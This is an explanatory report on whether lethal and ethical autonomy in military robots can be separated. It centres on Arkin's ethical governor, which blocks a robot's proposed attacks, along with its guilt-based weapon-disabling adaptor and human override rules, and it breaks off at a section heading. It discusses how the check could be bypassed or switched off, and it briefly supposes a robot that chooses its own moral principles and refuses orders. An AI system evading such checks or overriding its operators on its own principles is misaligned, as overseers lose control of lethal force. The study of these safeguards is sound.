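# Lethal autonomy and ethical autonomy in military robots: whether the two can be separated

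## What lethal autonomy and ethical autonomy mean

A military robot has lethal autonomy if, once someone has activated it, it can select and attack targets without further human action. It has ethical autonomy if it can decide for itself whether an action is morally permissible. The two ideas came together in the 2000s, when armed drones were already flying and some engineers expected later models to fire without waiting for an operator. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed that such weapons should carry software that checks each attack against the laws of war, the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. Whether engineers can separate the checking from the attacking depends a good deal on how one defines the two terms, and "ethical autonomy" has at least three meanings.

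### Lethal autonomy

The US Department of Defense sets out its policy on these weapons in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", but it does not define "lethal autonomy". The 2012 wording was "human operator". As the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the test as written is the same.

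The classification depends mainly on the word "select". If an officer picks out three particular tanks on a screen and releases missiles that track them, time the attack and steer themselves in, the officer has selected the targets, so the Department classes the weapon as *semi-autonomous*. If the officer instead sends a drone over a valley with instructions to destroy any tank of a certain model, the drone selects the targets and counts as autonomous, because under the Department's glossary a type of target is not a selected group of targets. The Department therefore classifies a weapon by what it leaves the operator to do, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is.

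The Department counts a weapon as autonomous if it can attack without further human input, even if a human can stop it. The definition therefore includes *operator-supervised* systems, which a human can halt in the middle of an engagement.

The official category is wider than lethal autonomy because it includes non-lethal force, but narrower because the directive does not apply to mines or cyber capabilities. Arkin's definition, in a 2017 chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), is close to the Department's. Following an earlier writer, he defines lethal autonomy as the ability to "pull the trigger" without a human initiating or confirming either the choice of target or the attack. He disagrees with the Department only on borderline cases. He lists mines and fire-and-forget missiles among the robotic weapons that already work without direct supervision, whereas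 the Department treats fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous. He adds that commanders still set a robot's mission, as they do a soldier's.

The definitions above come from the 2023 version of the directive, and the official wording may have changed since or may change soon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an update, and that period has passed.

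None of them requires a weapon to have a will or a conscience, but the word "autonomy" can suggest otherwise because engineers and philosophers use it differently. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it acts without supervision, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it finds its own way round a flat. Philosophers, especially those in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, use the word to mean self-government. It comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and an autonomous being in this sense acts on principles it has given itself. Arkin wrote in the UN chapter that for a roboticist autonomy "simply involves the delegation of decision-making to a machine" that a human has programmed beforehand. The philosopher's sense, he wrote, involves moral agency and free will, which no robot has and which he does not expect any robot to have for a long time. In a footnote to another essay, he disclaims the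 philosopher's sense outright.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), attributes much of the confusion in the literature to the difficulty of defining autonomy. A definition has to be broad enough to capture what excites or alarms people about these weapons, but it must not settle the ethical dispute in advance. The second requirement is easy to violate. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes AI systems that "make and act on decisions" about killing enemy soldiers. A "decision" about killing sounds like something for which a person could answer, whereas "select and engage" also fits a missile that dives at the nearest radar. In this report, lethal autonomy has only the engineer's sense of selecting and engaging targets.

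### The rules that an ethical component would apply

Four ideas from the laws of war and from military practice recur throughout the debate.

*Discrimination*, which lawyers usually call distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Suppose a patrol sees a man with a rifle beside a flock of sheep. The patrol may shoot him if he is an enemy fighter, but not if he is a herdsman who keeps the rifle for protection against thieves. From four hundred metres, a fighter and a herdsman can look alike.

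*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law gives no formula for comparing the two. For example, an enemy mortar crew firing from the roof of an apartment block is a lawful target, but silencing that one mortar with a bomb that would bring down the whole building, with forty residents inside, would very probably break the rule.

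*Military necessity* here means the military value of an attack. A bridge that enemy armour has to cross tonight has great military value, but almost none a week later, when the front has moved fifty kilometres past it. Lawyers also use the phrase more broadly, for the principle that a force may do what is needed to defeat the enemy as long as the law does not forbid it. In Arkin's prototype, military necessity is a number from 1 to 5 for each target.

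*Rules of engagement* are a military's orders on when and how its members may use force. At a checkpoint, the rules might allow soldiers to fire on an approaching car only after the driver has ignored a sign, a light and a warning shot. The rules are often stricter than the law, and they change from one mission to the next.

These rules differ greatly in how hard they are to program. The checkpoint order could be programmed almost as written, given sensors that can tell whether the driver saw the light. Discrimination is easy to state but hard to apply, because the robot has to find out who the man with the rifle is. For proportionality, it is not even clear what the program should compute.

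### Where the pairing comes from

Arkin developed the pairing of lethal and ethical autonomy in a project that the US Army Research Office funded from 2006. An early product was a 117-page technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. In January 2008, the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced the report's conclusion in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. In it, Arkin claimed to have laid the groundwork for a robot "capable of the ethical use of lethal force" but called these first steps very preliminary.

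Arkin's later magazine article, *Ethical Robots in Warfare* (2009), argued that robots could eventually behave more humanely in battle than human soldiers do. It listed "the reasons why ethical autonomy can succeed". A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. Engineers can build it without fear or anger and give it better sensors than human eyes, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin also hoped that robots serving alongside troops would report violations, and that their presence alone might reduce the number of violations. He did not consider the armed drones of the time, Predator and Reaper, fully autonomous, since humans directly supervised their use of weapons. But he expected the pace of combat to leave remote operators too little time to decide, and he concluded that robots would probably receive more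 authority to kill whether or not they had an ethical code.

A year later, Arkin used the phrase in the title of *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), where he paired the two kinds of autonomy as "ethical autonomy for lethal autonomous unmanned systems". Much of the paper is about human failure. He cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq, in which roughly one in ten reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. These self-reports show that the standard a robot would have to beat is lower than one might wish, but they are not evidence that a robot can beat it. Arkin says he is convinced that robots can, but a few pages later he says it is too early to tell whether the research will succeed. He also repeats, almost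 word for word, the technical report's sentence calling the first steps "very preliminary".

Arkin does not formally define ethical autonomy when he introduces it in either article, but his stated aims make his meaning fairly clear. People supply the ethical standard, and the machine applies it without human supervision. In 2009 his goal was to give robots a code "already established by humanity" in the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In 2010 it was to enforce international humanitarian law through *bounded morality*, a morality that applies only in narrow tactical situations. The projects he surveys under the heading "Ethical autonomy" in his 2017 chapter follow the same pattern. They include an undersea vehicle that must stay out of prohibited areas while it searches, software for civilian unmanned aircraft that takes its principles from the existing rules of airmanship, and a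 small eldercare robot that picks the action human ethicists have rated best beforehand. Arkin thought in 2017 that battlefield use of even this kind of autonomy was "likely a decade or two away".

### Three readings of ethical autonomy

Arkin's usage is the most modest of three that the phrase will bear.

On the first reading, *rule-following*, a machine has ethical autonomy if it obeys built-in rules without supervision. For example, a robot might store a map of hospitals and a rule against firing within two hundred metres of one. If it detects an enemy vehicle beside a hospital, it blocks its own shot without human involvement. "Ethical" here describes the content of the rules, and "autonomy" has its engineering sense of operating without supervision. The robot understands nothing about hospitals, and this reading does not require it to.

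The second reading requires *moral judgement*, which means seeing which features of a situation matter morally and what they call for, beyond applying a stated rule. George Orwell describes having an enemy soldier in range during the Spanish Civil War. The man was running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. The man was a combatant, no rule of discrimination or proportionality protected him, and no one drafting rules of engagement would think to include an exception for his situation. Orwell may or may not have been right, since a comrade might have died later because of his choice, but he responded to something that no one had listed for him in advance.

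Arkin's account of the difficulties of machine ethics suggests that even a good rulebook would leave a need for judgement outside such extreme cases. He reports that ethical codes are nearly always abstract, that their terms change meaning with context, and that their rules often conflict with no clear way to resolve them. If programmers settle all of these questions beforehand, the machine is only following rules. If any remain open on the battlefield, either a human has to settle them or the machine has to do something like judging.

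On the third reading, *self-legislation*, ethical autonomy means choosing one's own moral principles, which is how philosophers use "autonomy" in ethics. A robot with this capacity might conclude that its side is fighting an unjust war and stop firing altogether. It might also conclude that civilians who pay taxes to the enemy are fair targets. Arkin does not propose such a robot, and an army would probably have little reason to buy one. He does write that robots must have "the right to refuse an order" that is unethical, but this would be rule-following rather than self-legislation, because the robot would refuse on the basis of a law that humans wrote and programmers installed.

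Philosophers of technology had already built scales on which to place such machines. James Moor, in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), distinguished four classes:

- *Ethical-impact agents* are machines whose work has moral consequences, whatever their design. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that took the place of enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar.
- *Implicit ethical agents* behave acceptably because their designers built in safeguards. An aircraft autopilot is one. It contains no representation of right and wrong.
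- *Explicit ethical agents* represent moral categories, such as "permitted" and "forbidden", and compute with them.
- *Full ethical agents* make moral judgements and can justify them. Moor's model is the ordinary adult human, with consciousness, intentionality and free will.

A robot with rule-following ethical autonomy of Arkin's kind is an explicit ethical agent. A weapon with only a fixed safety catch is an implicit agent, and calling it ethically autonomous would credit it with its designers' thinking. Self-legislation requires a full ethical agent. Moral judgement is harder to place. People who consider it a matter of skilled performance will expect a very good explicit agent to manage it, while those who think it requires understanding or concern will not. Classifying machines cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about the nature of morality.

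*Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, places functional morality between operational morality and full moral agency. A machine has *operational morality* when its designers and users fully control the moral significance of its behaviour. It has *functional morality* when it can assess and respond to some morally relevant features of its situation, whether or not it is conscious or has free will. Functional morality ranges from systems that merely keep their behaviour within acceptable standards, such as those that follow rules, to systems that can evaluate some of the moral aspects of their own actions. A machine that imitated moral judgement well enough would therefore still have only functional morality.

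Wallach and Allen also treat autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations as separate dimensions. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy but almost no moral sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas handles moral considerations but does nothing by itself.

### Either one without the other

The same holds for weapons, at least if ethical autonomy means rule-following.

| System | Lethal autonomy | Ethical autonomy (rule-following) | Reason |
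|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | No | No | A pilot at a distance selects the target, judges the attack and fires |
| Loitering munition that finds its own target | Yes | No | It circles until its sensor detects a match, then attacks; it checks nothing further |
| Gun that locks itself | No | Yes | A person aims and pulls the trigger; software blocks the shot if it breaks a stored rule |
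| Robot with an ethical governor | Yes | Yes | It selects and attacks targets; Arkin's component checks each lethal action first and blocks those that break its rules |

Two rows of the table need qualification. The loitering munition entry fits a weapon like the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for radar emissions and dives at the source. Many other loitering munitions send video to an operator who chooses the target, and those belong with the remotely piloted drone. The gun entry applies only to a gun that contains rules about permissible shots. A gun that just refuses to fire for anyone but its owner is an implicit agent in Moor's sense.

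The table shows that the two capacities are distinct, so a buyer can't tell from the word "autonomous" whether a weapon checks its attacks. It does not show that the capacities stay separate when one machine has both. Engines and brakes can each exist without the other, but a driver can't conclude from this that a particular car's brakes will hold at its top speed. Arkin's proposal should be assessed on a claim about the last row of the table, that the ethical part of an armed robot is a real check on the attacking part and not just another name for some of its code.

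That claim holds only if three conditions are met. These conditions come from this reference's own analysis, and the next three sections test them in turn.

1. *Engineers can specify the ethical part apart from the attacking part.* They must be able to write down what it has to do, build it and test it without settling at the same time how the weapon finds and ranks its targets. If the only definition of "combatant" in the whole machine is whatever the targeting software outputs under that label, the ethical part has no standard of its own.

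2. *The ethical part can get the information it needs.* A rule against excessive civilian harm is idle in a machine that has no estimate of how many civilians are in the building. Borrowed information brings a related danger. Suppose the targeting software mistakes the herdsman for a fighter and passes on "fighter" as a fact. An ethical component with flawless rules will then approve the shot.

3. *Its verdict binds.* When the component forbids an attack, the attack must not happen. If the targeting software can route around the component, or a commander can switch it off at will, its output is advice. An override, a human's power to set aside the verdict, can also work in the other direction, with a person stopping an attack that the component has approved. This does much less damage to the condition, since a prohibition still stands when humans are free to add more prohibitions of their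 own.

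## Building ethics as a separate component: Arkin's ethical governor

The ethical governor is the fullest attempt to meet the first condition, that engineers can specify the ethical part of an armed robot separately from the attacking part. Arkin outlined it in *Governing Lethal Behavior* and then built a prototype with two colleagues at Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) call it a "bolt-on component". It sits between the controller, the software that chooses the robot's next action, and the actuators, the hardware that moves the robot and releases its weapons. Any lethal action has to pass through the governor, and they describe this as a deliberate bottleneck that forces a second opinion before the robot uses a weapon.

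They took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engines, which slowed an engine that ran too fast, whether it was pumping water or driving looms. They wanted their governor to be just as independent of the rest of the robot. They write that an engineer could fit it even to a purely reactive robot, one that responds directly to its sensors without planning ahead.

### The formal condition

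Let ρ (rho) stand for any response that the robot might make to its situation, and let U be the set of all lethal responses that are unethical. The governor has to guarantee that

ρ ∉ U for every response ρ that the robot carries out.

If the controller proposes a response in U, the governor replaces it with the null response, so the weapon does not fire. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account of the same design by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, adds that the governor may instead substitute an acceptable alternative. In both cases, the governor notifies the robot's planning software, so that the robot can try something else, and warns the operator.

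This condition is modest because it restricts only lethal force. A robot that never fired would satisfy it, even if it flew past a drowning child. The condition also doesn't specify which responses belong in U, so the governor's stored rules have to do that.

### What a stored rule looks like

Each rule, which the designers call a *constraint*, is a small record. The prototype's rule against attacking cultural property looks like this:

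| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art and science |
| Activity | Active |
| Logical form | Target discriminated AND target within proximity of a cultural landmark |

Only the type, the activity flag and the logical form affect the verdict. The descriptions and the origin let an operator find out why the robot did or did not fire. The general format also has a classification field, which groups constraints under headings such as discrimination or proportionality and so determines the order in which the governor applies them.

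The type is either *prohibition*, for circumstances in which the robot must not use lethal force, or *obligation*, for circumstances in which it must (for example, "Enemy convoys must be engaged").

The governor keeps its constraints in two memories. Long-term memory contains the prohibitions that hold on every mission, chiefly those from the laws of war, and nobody can change them without two-key permission. Short-term memory contains the rules of engagement for the current mission, which include both prohibitions and obligations. All of the robot's obligations therefore come from the rules of engagement, and the laws of war only restrict what it may do.

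### From proposed attack to verdict

The governor runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists, a human has assumed responsibility and the target has been classified with enough certainty. The robot's perception system assigns each candidate target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of confidence. Planners set a confidence threshold for each class before the mission. The robot may not fire if its confidence is below the threshold, although it may manoeuvre for a better look.

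When the controller proposes an attack, the governor takes these steps:

1. An *evidence generator* collects data from the sensors, the targeting software, the mission plan and the US military's information network. It turns them into logical assertions, statements that are either true or false, such as "target is within a kill zone" or "target is in proximity to a medical facility".
2. It posts the assertions on a *blackboard*, a store that the rest of the governor can read. It recomputes them each time the controller proposes something.
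3. A *constraint marshaller* fetches the active constraints from both memories, and a *constraint interpreter* matches them to the assertions.
4. The interpreter tests the prohibitions. Every one has to come out false, so a single true prohibition blocks the attack.
5. The interpreter tests the obligations. At least one has to come out true.
6. A *collateral damage estimator* looks for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm within the limit for this target.
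7. A *lethality permitter*, the gate to the actuators, either lets the attack through or turns it into something non-lethal. In the prototype, the robot then simply resumes its mission.

If a known target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor blocks the attack and the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

The fifth step is unusual, because the laws of war do not require an attack to be obligatory. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that the step helps assign responsibility. If the robot may fire only where a written obligation requires it, an operator can read the obligations beforehand and accept them. The step also makes the robot more restrained than the law requires, since it will not attack a lawful target that its orders do not cover.

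But the design has no category for attacks that the robot may make but need not. Suppose that Orwell's half-dressed soldier had run through a kill zone where the robot was under orders to engage enemy soldiers. No rule prohibits shooting him, an obligation requires it, and there are no civilians in the open trench to harm, so the governor would allow the shot. A later section discusses whether better rules could make room for a case like his.

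### How the estimator limits civilian harm

The governor deals with proportionality in the sixth step, for which the prototype needs figures for each weapon. The figures below are for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles. The authors call them hypothetical, so they are not evidence of how these weapons actually perform.

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
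|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 (500-pound bomb) | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The estimator starts with the most effective weapon and goes through the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It discards any position that would violate a prohibition, such as one that puts a hospital inside the radius of structural damage. For each of the others it adds up the expected structural damage and casualties into a total that the authors call "carnage", and it keeps the position with the lowest total. Then it compares the result with the limit for the target:

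| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage that the governor allows |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | Any, including high |

If the best position is within the limit, the estimator returns it. If it isn't, the estimator moves down to the next most effective weapon and searches again. When it runs out of weapons, it reports failure, and the governor blocks the attack. The main procedure printed in 2009 goes straight from optimising proportionality to engaging the target, and the rule that a failed search stops the attack appears only in the surrounding text. In the later paper, Arkin and colleagues added this rule to the procedure.

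The second table, also hypothetical, takes the place of the judgment that lawyers and commanders make about whether civilian harm would be excessive. Levels 3 and 4 allow the same damage. Level 5 has no limit, so if a target is important enough, only the prohibitions still protect civilians. The table doesn't define "low" or "high" as a number of deaths. Someone would have to choose those numbers before the table could guide a real weapon, and that choice would settle most of the hard cases.

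The search can also miss the option expected to kill the fewest civilians. Arkin and colleagues describe it as minimising collateral damage, and they invoke the *principle of double intention*, the philosopher Michael Walzer's requirement that attackers try to reduce civilian deaths and not merely avoid intending them. The printed procedure compares release positions for a given weapon, but it stops at the first weapon that meets the limit. If a bomb is expected to kill one bystander and the limit allows that, the procedure never checks whether a missile would kill none. A designer could fix this by making the search evaluate every weapon before choosing, but would then have to decide how much effectiveness to give up for each life saved. The prototype avoids that decision by considering the most effective weapon first.

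### Two simulated attacks

The authors tried the prototype in MissionLab, a robot simulation program their laboratory had developed. A simulated drone flies a set route with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. Its orders allow it to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. One zone contains a cemetery, and the other contains a hospital and an apartment building. No high-priority targets are known in the area, so the authors set the military necessity at 2.

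In the first case, the drone detects enemy soldiers at a funeral in the cemetery, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts four relevant assertions: the target is within a kill zone, it is discriminated, it is a muster (a gathering of soldiers), and it is near a cultural landmark. Because the target is both discriminated and near a cultural landmark, the cultural-property prohibition applies. The governor blocks the attack before checking the obligations or estimating the damage, and reports the constraint responsible to the planning software.

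Arkin and his colleagues modelled this case on a real event. Their responsibility paper cites a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor also blocked the attack, but only because someone had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The rule it applied protects such places and does not mention mourners. None of the three prohibitions printed in the governor paper would have protected the same men on the road to the burial if the road lay inside the kill zone, though the prototype contained further constraints.

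The second case is harder. The drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage enemy convoys applies, so the governor goes on to estimate the damage. The estimator rejects a release position for the GBU-12 that would damage the hospital, since the laws of war forbid it. It must also keep the apartment building outside the circle of structural damage to stay within the limit on collateral damage. It eventually finds a position that spares both buildings, but no position eliminates civilian casualties, and the governor permits an attack that may kill the people in the taxi.

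By the prototype's figures, the bomb damages structures within 500 feet but harms noncombatants within 2,000 feet, an area of more than a square kilometre. It could therefore leave an apartment block undamaged and still harm the residents. The estimator therefore has to count people as well as check buildings, and the authors report that its estimate of civilian casualties was low at the chosen position.

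The governor paper introduces both cases with a "relatively low" military necessity of 2, but calls the necessity "moderate" when it discusses the convoy. The verdict is the same if moderate means 3, because the paper classes the expected civilian harm as low, which the table allows at either level. At level 1, the governor would have had to look for another weapon or call off the attack. So whether the people in the taxi are put at risk can depend on a number that someone entered before the drone took off.

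### What the simulation tested

For the demonstration, the authors set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target the drone identified, though they expected a real robot's controller to be more restrained. This setting was sensible because any restraint the drone showed had to come from the governor. The two cases are therefore decent evidence that a separate component can hold back an attacking component that has no restraint of its own.

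Arkin, Ulam and Wagner set out to demonstrate feasibility, and their simulation shows that the governor's parts fit together and produce the verdicts that the rules imply. It is not evidence that the robot would behave well in a war, because they assumed accurate identification of targets and the prototype received correct evidence in both cases. They acknowledge that such identification is beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expect machines eventually to do it better than people. The cases also do not test Arkin's larger claim that robots could behave more humanely than soldiers. Testing that would require giving people and governors the same scenes, including some with misleading evidence, and counting the errors of each.

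Arkin received little or no feedback after handing in the project and could not say whether the Pentagon would use any of it, according to Paul Hyman, a science writer who interviewed him for *Communications of the ACM*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly funded a later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes a method for assessing whether an autonomous weapon is legally and ethically ready for use.

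### Constraints inside the controller

The governor is one of four ethical parts in Arkin's 2007 architecture. Another, *ethical behavioural control*, puts constraints inside the controller itself so that it does not propose unethical attacks. The authors expected a real robot to have this more restrained controller. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of such systems, distinguishes ethical behavioural control from the governor, which acts on attacks already proposed.

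Behavioural control separates ethics from lethal action less than the governor does, because its constraints are part of the code that generates attacks. An engineer who changes how the robot attacks may therefore also change how it restrains itself. However, a robot with both behavioural control and a governor has two chances to avoid a wrongful attack. The second chance helps much less if both rely on the same mistaken identification.

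### The ethical adaptor

The *ethical adaptor* deals with harm the robot has already done. It keeps a running total that Arkin and colleagues call "guilt", and as the total rises it switches off the robot's weapons, the most destructive first. The researchers adapted this variable from a psychological model of when people feel guilty, but they make it clear that the robot feels nothing.

After each attack the robot estimates the damage, using its own sensors and reports from people on the ground. The adaptor compares this with the estimate that the governor made beforehand. If the actual damage exceeds the prediction by more than a set threshold, the adaptor adds to the total:

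Guilt = a × (β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

The four βs measure friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, excess noncombatant casualties and excess structural damage, where "excess" means beyond what the target's military necessity allowed. Each σ is a weight. The term τ reflects any criticism the operator makes of the robot's conduct, and θ is a threshold set for the robot at the start of the mission. The factor a is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

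In the worked example, a robotic helicopter on a mission of medium importance attacks an enemy unit with a guided bomb. It expects no civilian harm. Two noncombatants die and a civilian building suffers heavy damage. The designers count this as an underestimate by one step for casualties and by one step for structures. The weights are infinity for a friendly casualty, 1 for a noncombatant casualty, 50 for each step of excess casualties and 25 for each step of excess structural damage. With no friendly casualties, and with θ and τ left out of the sum, the total is

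0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

out of a maximum of 100. That is above the threshold for bombs, so the helicopter loses them and continues with missiles and a chain gun. At the second target it uses missiles, again causes more civilian deaths than it predicted, and reaches the maximum. The adaptor then switches off every weapon. The helicopter can still scout, but it cannot fire until an operator overrides the adaptor or people have reviewed its conduct after the mission. The total never falls by itself.

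The designers chose these numbers arbitrarily and do not recommend them for real missions, but the example still shows what the adaptor responds to. The two deaths add 2 points before scaling, while the failure to predict them adds 50. If the helicopter had correctly predicted two permissible deaths, the adaptor would have added nothing. One friendly casualty disarms the robot at once. The same attack would score 77 on a mission of low importance and 38.5 on one of high importance.

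The adaptor therefore mainly detects when a robot's predictions are going wrong. This is useful because the governor's limits on civilian harm depend on accurate predictions. The adaptor works only if someone learns of the unexpected harm. In the example, ground forces near the target discovered the two deaths. Without their report, or sensors good enough to replace it, the helicopter would have kept access to its bombs.

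### The responsibility advisor

The *responsibility advisor* is a program for the people who send the robot out. Arkin and colleagues built part of it into MissionLab as a series of five screens. The operator first enters their name, military ID number and the date of their last training, which the program checks against a server. The operator then chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved. The third screen shows the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain language and with relevant real news cases, and the operator must accept each one. The fourth screen shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

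The design also lets people override the governor during a mission. A single operator can stop an attack immediately. Two people must authorise an attack that the governor has forbidden, and the operator must first read and acknowledge each rule the attack would break.

To test the five screens, an experimenter played a naive user in two missions. One was the funeral case. The other was based on video footage of an Apache helicopter crew who fired on three men planting a bomb and were then instructed to kill the one they had wounded. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times, so the program worked as intended. But the test could not show whether ordinary operators would read the screens or click through them, because the only user was an experimenter who already knew the system. The authors said that further experiments would examine whether the advice made people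 follow the law more often.

### Governors outside war

If the checking part really is separate, it should be possible to move it from a weapon to another kind of machine. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that he had designed the architecture to apply generally and that his laboratory already had an "intervening" governor for health care. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a survey that credits Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning, describes this version, which monitors the interaction between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. As in the weapon, one part turns observations into logical statements and another applies rules to them. When the rules call for it, the health care governor speaks or gestures. It therefore starts actions itself, whereas the military governor can only block or alter an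 action that the controller proposes.

Alan Winfield and his colleagues took a different approach with the *consequence engine*, which uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to simulate the result of each possible action, then filters the actions according to those predictions. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), which credits the idea of a governor to Arkin, applies formal verification to a scenario with a robot, a person and a hole. Formal verification is a mathematical check that a program has a stated property in every case its model covers. One such property was that the robot chooses an action that would put it in the hole only if every alternative would also put it in the hole, leave the person in the hole or involve the person in a collision. The property concerns how the choice relates to the predicted outcomes, so the proof holds even if the predictions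 are wrong.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield, put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer on top of an ordinary robot controller. Like Arkin, they leave the controller in place and have the layer moderate what it does.

A governor need not contain written rules at all. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on ETHICS, a set of short descriptions of actions with labels for whether each is morally acceptable. Their governor reads a description of what a simulated robot arm is about to do and computes a risk score:

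Risk = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × (1 − m) + 0.2 × v

Here p is the model's probability that the action is unsafe, m is the probability it gives to the more likely answer, and v is the variance of its probabilities. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task.

The model was right in about 73% of its test cases. It passed 1,173 acceptable actions and caught 866 unacceptable ones, but it wrongly flagged 324 acceptable actions and missed 419 unacceptable ones, about a third of the unacceptable total. During training, its error on unfamiliar examples grew while its error on the training examples shrank, a sign that it was memorising them. This governor occupies the same position as Arkin's, but with that error rate it would be a poor check on a weapon.

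*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) objects that governors and consequence engines evaluate single actions or short plans and so can miss a pattern that builds up over time. It proposes a successor that keeps a running measure of how far a machine has strayed, called "mechanical guilt". The objection is fair if the governor is considered alone. If a drone makes twenty attacks that each risk a taxi's occupants, the governor evaluates each one as though it were the first. Arkin's adaptor does keep a running total, but it adds to that total only when the harm exceeds the prediction, so twenty correctly predicted attacks would leave the total at zero.

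### Whether the first condition holds

The first condition holds for most of what the governor does. An engineer can write down the rule about cultural property, the boundaries of a kill zone or the ceiling on collateral damage without knowing how the weapon finds its targets, and can test these rules by entering assertions and checking the results. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan write that a more sophisticated constraint interpreter could replace theirs without changing the design, and the later governors show that the component's contents can change even more. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* notes that the architecture includes no recommendation about how to evaluate whether an act is permissible. Arkin specified where the check takes place and what follows from its result, but left the standard to whoever supplies the rules.

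The prototype mixes the two parts in one respect. The collateral damage estimator chooses the weapon and the release position, which are decisions about how to attack. But a designer could move the search for a weapon and position into the controller and have the governor only accept or reject the resulting attacks. The formal condition would still hold, because it requires only that no unethical attack gets through.

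Discrimination is harder to separate. The cultural-property rule contains the term "target discriminated", but the governor has no definition of its own for who counts as a combatant. It receives that label from the perception system, along with a measure of confidence. A rule-checker can therefore be specified separately from the part that attacks, but the governor adds only a confidence threshold to the perception system's judgment of who may be shot.

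## What the ethical component needs from sensors and commanders

The second condition is that the robot's ethical governor can get the information it needs. Other software or people supply most of the facts and numbers to which the governor applies its rules.

### What the governor is given

Six of the governor's inputs matter most:

| Input | Who supplies it | Does supplying it take moral judgement? |
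|---|---|---|
| The label "combatant" | The perception system, whose developers choose the classes and the training examples | Yes, when the developers decide who counts as a combatant in the examples |
| The certainty score for the label | The perception system | Very little; it is an estimate that testers can check against the facts |
| The threshold for the score | Mission planners | Yes; it sets how much risk of shooting a civilian is acceptable |
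| The military necessity number | Commanders or planners, before the mission | Yes; it sets how much civilian harm the governor allows |
| The list of protected places | Planners, using maps and intelligence | Some; the law names hospitals, but someone has to decide about a cemetery |
| The authorisation to use force | The commander who approves the mission and the operator who accepts its obligations | Yes; they decide that these targets are worth attacking at all |

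The threshold looks like a technical setting, but it implies a view about how bad different mistakes are. Suppose that shooting a fighter brings a benefit B, shooting a civilian does a harm H, and p is the probability that the target is a fighter. On average, shooting does more good than harm only if

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (H + B).

On this simple model, a threshold of 0.9 implies that shooting a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go, and a threshold of 0.99 implies that it is 99 times as bad. Planners may never think in these terms, and some would refuse to weigh the two harms against each other, but the robot will behave as though they had chosen a ratio.

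The list of protected places takes less judgement, but it goes out of date. When doctors move a clinic into a school, the rule against attacking hospitals protects it only if someone has updated the map or the robot can recognise a clinic.

Human soldiers, like the governor, rely on intelligence they haven't checked and orders they didn't write. But a soldier who has been told that a man is a fighter can still look at him and have doubts. The governor can't make this check unless its designers give it a source of information besides the targeting software.

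### How often a "combatant" would be a civilian

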